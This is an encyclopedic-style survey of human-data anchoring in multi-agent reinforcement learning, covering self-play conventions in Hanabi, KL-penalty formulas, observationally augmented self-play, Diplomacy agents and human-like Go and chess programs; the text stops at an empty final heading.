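# Human-data anchoring in multi-agent reinforcement learning beyond Diplomacy

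## Self-play, conventions and three ways to use human data

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error among other players, such as opponents in a board game, partners in a card game or other cars on a road. In self-play, its best-known method, a program practices with or against copies of itself. Self-play has produced programs that beat the best human players at chess, Go and poker. But many programs trained this way make poor partners for people, because they have only had to coordinate with copies of themselves. One remedy is human-data anchoring, in which designers fit a model to records of human behavior and penalize the program during training for departing from that model. Other remedies use such records differently, and a few don't use them.

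In reinforcement learning, an agent (the learning program) observes a situation, chooses an action and sometimes receives a reward, such as +1 for a win. The agent learns a policy, a rule that gives each available action a probability in each situation, and training adjusts this policy to collect more reward. When there are other players, the reward also depends on their policies, so a policy can only be judged relative to theirs. A best response is a policy that scores highest with or against a given fixed partner or opponent. When every player's policy is a best response to all the others, the policies form a Nash equilibrium, and no player can gain by changing alone.

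In self-play, one agent plays every side and improves them all together. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) note in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* that if self-play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium. Behavioral cloning, by contrast, needs no reward. It uses supervised learning to train a network to predict what people did in the situations they faced. The cloned policy behaves roughly as a person would, though usually a little worse. Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* that cloned policies in chess, Go and Diplomacy often underperform the players they imitate.

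### Mistakes that help and mistakes that hurt

Theory gives a good reason to ignore human data in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A sound self-play algorithm converges to a minimax equilibrium. In a balanced game, a player who follows that equilibrium will not lose on average against any opponent, so the agent does not need to know how people play. Even if the game has several equilibria, the players do not need to agree on one beforehand. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) explain in *The Hanabi Challenge* that equilibria in these games are interchangeable, so each player can follow a different one without either being worse off.

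Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, use two small game trees to show how cooperation differs from competition. In both trees, the agent moves left or right, and then a human chooses left or right. In the competitive tree, the human wants the agent's score to be low. The agent works out the human's best reply to each move and goes right, where it expects 3. If the human then makes a mistake, the agent gets 7. An opponent's mistake can only raise the agent's score above what it expected.

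In the cooperative tree, both players receive the same payoff. The agent goes left because it expects a sensible partner to complete the path to 8, the best outcome in the tree. The human picks the wrong branch, and both get 1, the worst outcome available. The agent fails because it assumes its partner will play well, an assumption that was cautious and harmless in the first tree.

The guarantee in zero-sum games applies only to the equilibrium, which simple self-play does not always reach. Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues warn in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* that an agent can cycle through strategies, learning A, which beats B, which beats C, which beats A. Self-play also succeeded in six-player poker, where the players have little reason to help one another. Its success therefore seems to depend on how much a player needs the cooperation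 of others, rather than strictly on the number of players.

Coordination can also fail when neither player makes a mistake. Hu and colleagues describe a game in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score a point if they choose the same one. An agent trained by self-play settles on one lever and scores 1 every time it plays with itself. Two agents from separate training runs may settle on different levers, so they score 0.1 on average, the same as strangers choosing at random. Each lever is a possible convention, meaning one of several equally workable ways to coordinate that succeeds only if all players use it, like driving on the left or on the right.

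More computing power does not solve this. Bakhtin and colleagues argue, for example, that agents that learned to talk only by talking to each other would almost certainly not end up speaking English, however long they trained.

### Hanabi

The card game Hanabi has become the standard setting for studying conventions. It is fully cooperative, and players hold their cards facing outward, so they see their partner's hand but never their own. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards. The deck has 50 cards in five colors, ranked 1 to 5, and the players try to build one stack per color in ascending order. Each card on a stack earns a point, for a maximum of 25.

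On each turn a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays a card. A hint names a color or a rank and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches it. Giving a hint uses a token. The team starts with eight tokens and regains one when a player discards. If a played card does not fit on its stack, the team loses one of its three lives. The game ends when the team loses its third life. Under the published rules the team then scores zero, although many researchers let it keep its points.

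Hints are scarce by design. Bard and colleagues count at most 29 in a game, too few to give the color and rank of all 25 cards the team needs to play. Good players therefore use hints to convey more than their literal content. If a partner points to a single red card early in the game, the partner probably means that the card is playable, and human beginners infer this in their first game.

Self-play agents also learn to give hints extra meanings, but these can be arbitrary. Foerster, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained a two-player agent that averaged 24.17 points when playing with itself. They found that the agent used a hint of "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was playable, and in more than 80 percent of cases the partner played that card as its next action. This convention is useful because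 players usually know least about the card they have just drawn. The researchers estimated that such conventions carried about 40 percent of the information the agent conveyed. But the rules of Hanabi treat all five colors alike, so blue and white would have worked just as well, and a person who hears "red" could not guess what it means.

Agents trained by self-play can score much lower with new partners. Hu and colleagues trained a dozen agents by one self-play method, varying the network and the random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points when playing with themselves, but only 2.52 in cross-play, where they were paired with agents they had not trained with.

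The same researchers then paired 20 members of a board game club with a better self-play agent, one that scored 20.99 even when playing with versions of itself trained in separate runs. With the club members it averaged 9.15, and 85 percent of the games ended in the loss of all three lives. The players knew Hanabi but were not experts, and 20 games is a small sample. Still, chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, which suggests that agents can coordinate well with one another but poorly with people.

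### Starting point, anchor, partner

Records of human play contain the conventions that self-play cannot guess. Researchers have put them into training in three ways.

The simplest is seeding, in which reinforcement learning begins from a cloned policy instead of from random behavior. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is the famous example. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (2016) describes a network that improved through self-play, starting with the weights of a network trained by supervised learning to predict expert moves. Seeding spares the agent a long search for basic competence, but it does not keep the agent's play close to human play afterwards. When Bakhtin and colleagues seeded a Diplomacy agent with a cloned policy and let it train without further restraint, its play moved away from that of people as training went on.

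An anchor is a fixed policy, learned from human data, that restrains the agent throughout training. The agent's penalty for departing from the anchor grows with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. A weight called the anchor strength, λ, sets how much the penalty counts against the reward.

In simulated driving, *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024) used an anchor cloned from only 30 minutes of driving data. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared agents with and without an anchor. Both kinds learned to drive about equally well, but the unanchored agent kept moving further from human behavior for as long as training lasted, which a designer who watched only the task score would have missed.

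AlphaStar, the StarCraft II program of Vinyals and colleagues, combined seeding with an anchor. Each agent started as a copy of a policy learned from human replays and was penalized for diverging from that policy. The human data served mainly to guide exploration rather than to make the agents compatible with human partners, since AlphaStar played only against opponents.

Human data can also be used to model the other player. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning to play a simplified version of the cooperative cooking game *Overcooked* with a partner policy cloned from human play. The aim is a best response to people, so the agent need not behave like a person itself and may, for example, work fast to complement a slow partner.

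The clone is the weak point because it has no well-defined reaction to situations outside its data, as Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) observe in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. An agent training with the clone can discover odd actions that happen to draw a useful response from it but would only baffle a person. The paper's Hanabi agent, piKL3, therefore uses human data both to build a partner model and as an anchor that keeps the agent's replies close to what people do.

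Many of these studies also use cloned policies, called human proxies, to test the finished agent. A human proxy plays no part in training, so Carroll and colleagues built theirs from a separate share of the data. An agent tested on the same clone it trained with would get credit for learning that clone's quirks.

### The precedent of Diplomacy

The best-known case for anchoring comes from Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players fight over Europe and can hardly advance without temporary allies. In the no-press version, players cannot talk, and an order to support an ally's attack works only if it exactly matches the attack the ally has ordered. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent called DORA purely by self-play. DORA beat top human players in a two-player version of the game, where nobody needs an ally, with an average score of 78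 percent. The following year, Bakhtin and colleagues entered DORA in a 200-game tournament of the seven-player game with 62 people and two versions of Diplodocus, an agent trained by self-play with a human anchor. Each game had one program and six people, so an equal share of the points was about 14 percent. DORA averaged 13 percent and ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games, while the Diplodocus agents averaged 27 and 26 percent and ranked first and third. With standard errors of three to four points, these results leave little doubt that Diplodocus did far better than DORA among these players, but they do not prove that it outplays the best humans.

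### Strength and novelty

Pulling an agent toward human play also pulls it toward human mistakes, which may reduce its strength, meaning its performance on a stated measure such as a rating, score or success rate. The same pull may also reduce novelty, meaning effective behavior that is absent or rare in the human data.

An agent's strength depends on who else is playing. When one copy of SearchBot, an older agent that had learned from human games, joined six copies of DORA, it scored 1.1 percent of the points. When one DORA joined six SearchBots, it scored 11.0 percent. Both scores are below an equal share, so neither agent can be called stronger in general. Even a second DORA, trained by the same method from a different random seed, scored only 3.2 percent when it joined six copies of the first.

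Even in the two-player game, where a policy that is safe against every opponent exists in theory, training only approximated that policy. DORA had just defeated top humans, but a program the researchers built solely to beat it won 90.5 percent of its games against DORA.

An anchor to human data does harm when it suppresses new moves that work whether or not other players understand them, such as a new winning move in Go. The "red" and "yellow" hints are also novel, and they are highly effective between two copies of the same agent, but a human partner loses nothing if an anchor removes them. Human data can also broaden what an agent tries. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a StarCraft II agent that has learned to fight with ground units does worse at first if it builds aircraft and handles them clumsily, so an agent learning only by trial and error tends to abandon aircraft before they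 become useful. Human replays kept such strategies in use long enough for the agent to learn them.

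## How a penalty for departing from human play works

An anchored agent chooses each action by weighing its expected reward against how often people take it. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) set out a standard way to do this in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* and tested it in chess, Go, Diplomacy and Hanabi.

### From the penalty to a policy

Consider a single decision. Let Q(a) be the value of action a, meaning the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a now. Let anchor(a) be the probability that the cloned human policy gives to a, and policy(a) the probability that the agent gives to it. The KL divergence of the policy from the anchor is

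KL(policy‖anchor) = Σ policy(a) · ln[policy(a) / anchor(a)],

where the sum runs over all available actions and ln is the natural logarithm. It is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. The anchored agent looks for the policy that maximizes

Σ policy(a) · Q(a) − λ · KL(policy‖anchor).

At the maximum, shifting a sliver of probability from one action to another cannot improve the total. An extra sliver on action a changes the total at the rate Q(a) − λ · ln[policy(a) / anchor(a)] − λ, so this rate must be the same for every action. Solving for the policy gives

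policy(a) = anchor(a) · exp(Q(a)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025), which uses the same formula to train language models, proves that this is the only maximum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the formula as an update of beliefs: the anchor is the starting belief about what to do, and the reward is the evidence that revises it.

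When λ is very large, Q(a)/λ is close to zero for every action, so the policy nearly equals the anchor. As λ approaches zero, the policy concentrates its probability on the most valuable action that has nonzero probability under the anchor. If the anchor gives an action zero probability, the policy does too, however valuable the action and however small λ is.

Suppose an agent has three moves. People usually play A, sometimes play B and seldom play C, which is the best of the three.

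| | Move A | Move B | Move C | Mean value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 20 | 21 | 24 | |
| Anchor | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 20.5 |
| Policy at λ = 5 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 20.7 |
| Policy at λ = 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.66 | 22.8 |

At λ = 5, the agent plays almost as people do and scores about 0.2 points more than the anchor. At λ = 1, it plays C two-thirds of the time and scores 2.4 points more, but someone who expected it to play A would usually be wrong.

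The agent can always avoid the penalty by copying the anchor, so it departs only when the extra reward is at least as large as the penalty, which limits how far it can stray. Jacob and colleagues prove a version of this for repeated play among any number of players. The KL divergence of the agent's average policy from the anchor ends up no higher than D/λ, where D is an upper bound on the agent's possible rewards and λ is the penalty's weight.

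For two-player zero-sum games, Jacob and colleagues also bound the loss in strength. If both players use the method, their average policies approach an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which neither player could gain more than λ · ln(1/p) by changing policy alone. The term p is the smallest probability the anchor gives to any action. With the anchor in the table and λ = 1, the bound is 3 points. If p were one in a million, the bound would be almost 14 points.

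These are worst cases, and a weak anchor can help. In no-press Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues entered one searching agent against six copies of the cloned policy, so an equal share of the points was 14 percent. The agent took about 46 percent without an anchor, 53 percent at λ = 0.001 and 21 percent at λ = 0.1. This test favored the anchor because the search also used the clone to predict the other players, which were copies of the clone. In a mixed pool of eight agents, the advantage was smaller, at 32.9 percent for the anchored agent against 31.3 percent for the best unanchored one.

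### The price of a rare move

An agent that samples from the anchored policy will sometimes pick a poor action that had a small probability. To avoid this, a greedy agent always takes the action with the highest

Q(a) + λ · ln anchor(a).

An agent plays greedily when it always takes the most probable action under the anchored policy. This suits cooperative games, where no opponent can exploit its predictability. The Hanabi clone of Jacob and colleagues averaged 8.8 points with a copy of itself when both sampled their actions, and 19.7 when both played greedily.

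The greedy rule puts a price on unusual behavior. It selects a rare move over a common one only if

Q(rare) − Q(common) > λ · ln[anchor(common) / anchor(rare)].

In the example, people play A 14 times as often as C, and ln 14 is about 2.64. Since C is worth 4 points more than A, a greedy agent plays C only when λ is below about 1.5. It never plays B, because B overtakes A only when λ falls below 0.97, and by then C is ahead of both. A small change in λ can therefore move a greedy agent straight from the most common human move to the least common one, whereas a sampling agent shifts gradually.

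The penalty is logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in a move's frequency adds 2.3λ. Merely unusual moves incur a fairly small penalty. For very rare moves, the penalty depends on tiny probabilities that the clone has little data to estimate. If the clone gives a move a probability of one in a million when the true figure is one in ten thousand, the penalty is 4.6λ too large.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that an overconfident anchor can also disrupt training. In one experiment, the researchers kept a demonstration policy's average action fixed, with performance at 60 percent of the best possible, and narrowed the spread of actions around that average. As the spread approached zero, the penalty and the training updates became extremely large, and the agent learned slowly or not at all.

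The strength of a given λ also depends on the scale of the reward. A λ of 0.1 is a strong anchor in Diplomacy, where scores run from 0 to 1, but a weak one in Hanabi, where a perfect game earns 25 points. To build piKL3, Hu and colleagues used values of around 1 to 10 to imitate Hanabi players of different skill, and 0.1 to train the agent that would partner with them. At λ = 10, a move that people play one-fourteenth as often as another must be worth 26 points more to offset the anchor, which is more than a whole game can yield. At λ = 0.1 it needs only about a quarter of a point more, so the anchor mostly matters when two moves are worth nearly the same, and then it favors the one people play more often.

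### Two directions of KL divergence

The penalty so far has been KL(policy‖anchor), which averages over the actions the agent takes. Many systems use

KL(anchor‖policy) = Σ anchor(a) · ln[anchor(a) / policy(a)],

which averages over the actions people take. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, used it to build human proxies for Hanabi, and both of the driving studies described earlier used it as well.

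A penalty on KL(policy‖anchor) mainly discourages an agent from playing moves that people almost never play, while a penalty on KL(anchor‖policy) mainly discourages it from abandoning moves that people do play. If an agent that starts out identical to the anchor devotes half its play to a move with an anchor probability of one in a million, KL(policy‖anchor) rises to about 6.2, but KL(anchor‖policy) rises only to 0.7. If the agent instead takes a move that people play a quarter of the time and cuts its probability to one in a million, KL(policy‖anchor) rises only to 0.3, but KL(anchor‖policy) rises to 2.9.

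The best policy changes accordingly. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), another study of language-model training, derives the optimum under KL(anchor‖policy):

policy(a) = λ · anchor(a) / (c − Q(a)),

where c is a constant, larger than any of the values, that makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the three moves above and λ = 1, this gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.17, 0.08 and 0.75, so the agent plays the rare move more often than it did under KL(policy‖anchor). At λ = 0.1 it still plays A, the usual human choice, almost 2 percent of the time. The exponential formula would cut A to less than one in a quadrillion.

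The two directions of KL divergence differ most for a move that never occurs in the anchor. Suppose the anchor gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The agent can never play C under KL(policy‖anchor), but under KL(anchor‖policy) it can if λ is below about 3.7, and at λ = 1 it plays C about 73 percent of the time. In practice, a neural network seldom gives any action a probability of exactly zero, so KL(policy‖anchor) only penalizes such a move more heavily than KL(anchor‖policy) does.

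Penalizing KL(anchor‖policy) leaves the agent freer to take actions humans rarely take than penalizing KL(policy‖anchor) does. Such an action could be a better way to merge into traffic or a private signal no human partner would understand. The agent will also still make common human mistakes some of the time, at least when it samples its actions.

It is unclear how much the direction of the KL penalty matters in practice. Jacob and colleagues used both directions and did not find the exact form of the penalty critical. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compared them when training a small language model on mathematics, and KL(policy‖anchor) did better. The paper's explanation is that KL(anchor‖policy) kept the model's choices more spread out than is useful for mathematical reasoning. That result may not carry over to games, where varied play can be useful.

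Driving researchers have not settled on one direction for the KL penalty either. *SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) penalized KL(policy‖anchor) when training simulated road users. It also rewarded the agent with the log-probability of its action under a model of human driving, weighted by α. For a single decision, adding this reward raises the penalty on a rare action, relative to a common one, from λ · ln(p_common/p_rare) to (λ + α) · ln(p_common/p_rare). The larger penalty suits simulated traffic, which should resemble real traffic, but leaves less room for useful novelty.

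### Where the penalty enters

An agent can apply the anchor while searching for a move, while learning the values of actions or while adjusting its policy directly.

Tree search of the kind AlphaGo made famous contains an anchor already. The program simulates many continuations from the current position. Each simulation follows the move with the highest

Q(a) + c · anchor(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1),

where N is the number of simulations so far, n(a) is the number that tried move a, and c is a constant the designer sets. The second term is a bonus that shrinks as the program tries a move more often, so the simulations spread out until the leading moves have roughly equal scores. If policy(a) is the share of simulations that tried a, equal scores imply that policy(a) is about λ · anchor(a) / (constant − Q(a)), with λ = c/√N. This is the optimum under KL(anchor‖policy). *Monte-Carlo tree search as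 regularized policy optimization* (2020) establishes the general result for AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor.

In AlphaZero, the anchor is the program's own network, trained by self-play. Jacob and colleagues replaced it with a network trained on human games. With that anchor, the search predicted human moves in chess and Go better than the network did alone. A larger exploration constant c strengthens the anchor. More simulations weaken it if c stays fixed, although Jacob and colleagues give the relation as λ ∼ c√N, where λ is the anchor's strength and N is the number of simulations, which would mean that more simulations strengthen it.

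This kind of search does not work when players move simultaneously or hide information. Jacob and colleagues wrote piKL-hedge for Diplomacy. In this algorithm, every player repeatedly chooses an action, observes what the others chose and updates a running total of how well each action would have done. After many rounds, each player's policy approaches anchor(a) · exp(average value of a / λ), scaled so that the probabilities sum to 1. The agent considered at most 30 likely actions per player, all sampled from the clone. This shortlist also limited novelty, because the agent could not choose an action missing from it, whatever the value of λ.

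In Hanabi, the agent estimates each action's value by repeatedly guessing its own hidden cards and playing the game out from each guess. It then applies the exponential formula to these estimates.

Search is slow, so it helps to build the anchor into training. Q-learning trains a network to estimate the value Q(a) of each action a. After each step, it moves the estimate toward the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next action, which is normally the one with the highest Q. In piKL3, the next action is instead the one with the highest Q(a) + λ · ln anchor(a). The penalty affects the choice of next action but is not subtracted from its value, so Q still estimates the points the agent will score if it keeps playing in an anchored way.

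Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making actions more probable if they turned out better than expected. The driving agents use a popular version called PPO, which limits how much the policy can change in one update. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* adds λ · KL(anchor‖policy) to the quantity that PPO minimizes. *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* and Dizdarević and colleagues instead weight the PPO term by 1 − λ and the penalty by λ, where λ runs from 0 to 1 and 0.5 weights the two equally. λ values are therefore not directly comparable between the two formulas.

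A penalty in the loss affects only the agent's current decision. If the designer subtracted it from the reward instead, the agent would also learn to avoid situations in which it expected to depart from human behavior later. The programs compute the penalty in the situations the agent reaches during training. Some of these never occur in the human data, and there the penalty depends on how the clone extrapolates from the human play it was trained on.

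### Observationally augmented self-play

Before these systems, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, had used recorded behavior to steer self-play without building an anchor policy at all. Their method, OSP for short, gives the agent a small set of examples, each pairing a situation with the action that a member of the group took in it. The agent trains by self-play and minimizes

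self-play loss − λ · Σ ln policy(action | situation),

where the sum runs over the examples. The second term is ordinary behavioral cloning. Apart from a constant and a scale factor, it equals KL(anchor‖policy) with the recorded behavior as the anchor, computed only in the recorded situations. Everywhere else, self-play has to work out what follows from the convention.

Identifying which convention people use can take very little data because most possible policies are not stable conventions. An agent that knows everyone drives on the same side of the road can learn which side from a few observations of traffic, though it would need far more to learn to drive.

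Lerer and Peysakhovich support the idea with a theorem about a simpler procedure, in which two players take turns switching to a best response to each other. Each convention has a basin of attraction, the set of starting policies from which this process ends at that convention. They prove that if the players change their starting policies to match the recorded actions, every starting policy that already led to the group's convention still does. They also prove that there is at least one situation in which recording the conventional action makes the basin larger.

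The result requires that the players use deterministic policies, that the process always converge, and that the recorded actions come from an equilibrium. The game must also have a property called Markov strategic complements, which means that when one player moves closer to a convention, the other player's best response does not move away from it. Driving on the right is an example, since it becomes more attractive as more people do it.

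The theorem covers the starting point of training, not the OSP loss, which applies throughout. Lerer and Peysakhovich warn that permanent pressure to match the data can create equilibria that the original game lacked. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who chose the same letter. Normally the only stable outcomes are all A and all B, but if one player must always choose A, it is also stable for the other four to choose B. Reducing λ to zero during training removes this risk, although a constant λ of 1 caused no visible problems in their experiments. *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020), a follow-up, says that starting from a model trained on such data can only improve the chance of learning the desired policy, but the theorem supports this only for games that meet its conditions.

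The researchers tested OSP in three simulated games. In the first, ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination they reached and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Across 20 training runs, self-play produced two incompatible conventions, driving on the left and on the right. The researchers then placed a new agent among nine that already shared a convention. OSP needed only twenty examples, two for each of the ten agents, to learn the correct side, but cloning the same examples did not produce a competent driver.

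In the second game, a speaker saw which of three landmarks was the goal and sent one of 20 symbols to a listener, who had to move there. Even if the speaker uses only one symbol per landmark, there are 6,840 possible languages. Agents from separate self-play runs could not understand each other. Cloning was enough to train a speaker, who only had to match three goals to three symbols. A listener also had to learn to move. Cloning a listener failed badly with fewer than 1,024 examples, while OSP did well with comparatively few.

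The third game was a Stag Hunt, in which two agents could collect plants for 1 point each or catch a stag together for 5 points each. An agent that reached the stag alone got nothing. Early in training neither agent hunts reliably, so both learn to collect plants, and self-play agents never learned to hunt together in any run. To create hunting partners, the researchers trained 40 pairs with altered rewards that made plants worthless and gave a small reward for hunting alone. They then used OSP to train new agents under the original rewards, with examples of the hunters' play. With a moderate number of examples, these agents often learned to hunt, and they scored more with a hunting partner than two self-play agents scored together. The examples made the agents stronger as well as more compatible, because they led them to a better convention than they would have found alone.

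The partners in all three games were trained programs that had settled into a stable convention. Carroll and colleagues object that OSP assumes the partners an agent meets later will have done the same. People often play badly, so their behavior may not be an equilibrium, and an agent that only plays its part in an equilibrium may be poorly prepared for them. Hu and colleagues add that OSP may be unable to represent the mix of very different skill levels in a large dataset.

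The objection matters less in games where people follow a convention and occasionally slip, as drivers do, because a few examples can still identify the convention. But the agent trains with another learner pursuing the same reward, and nothing in the method ensures that this partner will make the mistakes a person would. An agent trained this way could still fail in the cooperative game tree described earlier.

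## Human games as a starting point or a constraint in Go and chess

Go and chess are the easiest games in which to measure how much playing strength an agent loses by relying on human data. Both are two-player zero-sum games, so an agent has no partner to coordinate with. Programs that learned without human games play both far better than people do, so they are a fixed reference for judging programs that start from human play or have to stay near it.

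### From AlphaGo to AlphaGo Zero

AlphaGo used two neural networks, a policy network that proposed moves and a value network that estimated who would win. DeepMind first trained the policy network on 30 million positions from human expert games, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). The value network learned to predict the winners of the program's games against itself. During a match, a tree search combined both networks with rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end. The first version beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in October 2015. A later version with larger networks, AlphaGo Lee, beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one in March 2016.

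*Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which trained without the human games that AlphaGo had started by imitating. AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and the rules of Go. For each move of self-play, it ran a search of 1,600 simulations guided by its network. The search usually found better moves than the network proposed alone, so training pushed the network toward the search's choices, and the improved network then guided the next search.

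AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training and beat it 100–0 in a match after 72 hours. A second version of AlphaGo Zero, with twice as many layers, trained for 40 days and then beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. DeepMind had first trained AlphaGo Master on human games, and that program had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

Silver and colleagues also rated the programs in a tournament on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

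| Version | Human games | Networks | Handcrafted features and rollouts | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Yes | Separate policy and value | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Yes | Separate, larger | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Yes | Combined, residual | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | Combined, residual | No | 5,185 |

AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence about the effect of human data, because much else changed between the two programs. To test the network design separately, the researchers trained four networks on the same set of self-play games. Switching to a residual network, a design that makes very deep networks easier to train, added more than 600 Elo points. Merging the policy and value networks into one added about 600 more. AlphaGo Zero finished 1,446 points above AlphaGo Lee, so the new design could account for most of the gap. Hardware can't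 explain the gap, since AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's specialized chips and AlphaGo Lee ran on 48.

AlphaGo Master is a much closer comparison. It had the same network architecture, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but it started from human games and kept the older program's handcrafted features and rollouts. The two programs differed by 327 points, and there is no way to tell how much of that came from the human games. Starting from human games was clearly unnecessary, but it did not hold AlphaGo Master to a human level. If human games do limit a program that goes on to learn by self-play, that limit is well above the level of the best professionals.

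DeepMind soon extended the approach to other games in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017).

### Predicting human moves and winning games

Silver and colleagues compared learning from human games with learning from self-play, using the same network architecture for both. They trained one copy of the smaller AlphaGo Zero network to predict moves in amateur games from an online Go server. This copy was the stronger player at first, but the self-play version beat it within 24 hours of training.

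The human-trained network was still better at predicting human moves. On a separate set of professional games, its first choice matched the professional's move 54.3 percent of the time, against 49.0 percent for the self-play network. The gap is small considering that the self-play network was trained without any human games. Professionals often play the best move, and a strong program finds many of the same moves on its own. The larger self-play network, which trained for 40 days, matched 51.3 percent, so more training and a bigger network did not make its play less like that of humans on this measure.

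The smaller self-play network also predicted the winners of the professional games more accurately than the human-trained network, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. A sentence in the paper's text reverses this comparison.

Some self-play programs play less like people. Jacob and colleagues found that three networks from KataGo, a leading open-source Go program, matched only about 35 to 43 percent of human moves. These figures are not directly comparable with AlphaGo Zero's because the test games were different.

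During training, AlphaGo Zero found several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals use, and later played previously unknown variations more often than the known ones. A strong anchor to human games would have discouraged those new variations.

### Why clones play below the people they copy

Chess programmers traditionally made weaker opponents by limiting how far ahead an engine could look. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) found that this did not make the engine's moves more human, and introduced Maia, a chess program trained only to predict people's moves. Maia is a set of nine cloned policies that play without search, each fitted to Lichess players at one rating level, from 1100 to 1900.

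The weakest Maia models can outplay the people they copy. Beginners blunder in different ways, so their most common move may still be sound, and a model that plays its most probable moves will avoid the individual blunders. This advantage disappears as the players get better. Jacob and colleagues observe that the models' strength rises much more slowly than the rating of the players they are trained on. Maia1900, which is trained on players rated 1900 to 1999, plays below their level except in bullet games, which leave little time to think. In Go, models trained to imitate master-level games have likewise reached only a middling expert level on online servers.

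The exception for bullet games suggests that the clones lack lookahead. A strong player checks an attractive move by working through the replies. A clone selects a move without this check, so it can reproduce the player's intuition but has no way to detect that an attractive move loses a piece.

### Search anchored to human play

Jacob and colleagues added the missing calculation with tree search, using the clone as the anchor. In chess, the clone was Maia. For Go, they trained a network on about 73,000 professional games played between 1900 and 2014 and tested it on about 6,500 games from 2015 and 2016. The networks used to evaluate positions during the search were also trained on human games, so these agents used no self-play. The search ran only 50 simulations per move.

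The experiments varied the exploration constant c, which sets the strength of the anchor. With 50 simulations, λ is about one-seventh of c, on a scale where a win counts 1 and a loss −1. The experiments measured how often the agent's first choice matched the human move, and included 1,000 games against the unaided clone at each setting. The chess figures below are for Maia1900, and a draw counts as half a win.

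| c | λ | Chess: moves matched | Chess: score against clone | Go: moves matched | Go: score against clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | – | 53.2% | – | 57.8% | – |
| 10 | 1.43 | 53.6% | 72.2% | 58.1% | 73.2% |
| 5 | 0.71 | 54.0% | 79.5% | 58.3% | 80.5% |
| 2 | 0.29 | 54.3% | 88.0% | 58.5% | 87.6% |
| 1 | 0.14 | 53.8% | 92.2% | 58.1% | 94.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 52.4% | 94.4% | 57.1% | 96.4% |

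At c = 2, the anchored agent won almost nine games in ten and also predicted people better than the clone did. Both improved because the people in the data play better than the clone, so search first removes errors that the clone makes and people usually don't. With a weaker anchor, search starts to remove errors that people do make, and the agent becomes stronger but less human.

In both games the trade-off begins at about c = 2. At c = 1 the agent still predicts human moves slightly better than the clone does. Loosening the anchor further to c = 0.5 makes its predictions worse than the clone's and adds only about two wins per hundred games. For weaker players, the trade-off begins at a tighter anchor. The search based on the 1100-rated model predicted best at c = 5, where it beat the clone by just 0.2 points, and it was already worse at c = 2.

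Matching the first choice is a lenient test because it ignores the probabilities the model gives to other moves. Jacob and colleagues therefore also computed the cross-entropy, which is high when a model gives low probability to the moves people chose. For Maia1900, it improved from 1.440 to 1.418 at c = 2, but at c = 1 it was 1.443, no better than the clone. On this test, the model can gain less strength before its play becomes less human.

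The scores against the clone can also partly reflect chance, because both sides sampled their moves and the clone sometimes lost by sampling a bad one. When the researchers made both sides stick more closely to their preferred moves, the chess agent's score at c = 10 dropped from 72 to 62 percent. At c = 1, where the anchor is weaker, the score stayed at about 93 percent, so the advantage there does not depend on the clone sampling bad moves.

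Search improved predictions more when players had longer to think, which is further evidence that it stands in for human calculation. In three-minute games, search improved the prediction of 1900-rated players by 0.8 points. In games with 15 minutes per player and 15 extra seconds per move, it added 2.2 points, though with a standard error of about half a point.

The experiment did not include games against people, so it could not establish how the agents would rate against human players. It also does not show how much an anchor would weaken a program like AlphaGo Zero, because even without an anchor these agents would have relied on position judgments learned from human games.

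### Human-like chess programs with search

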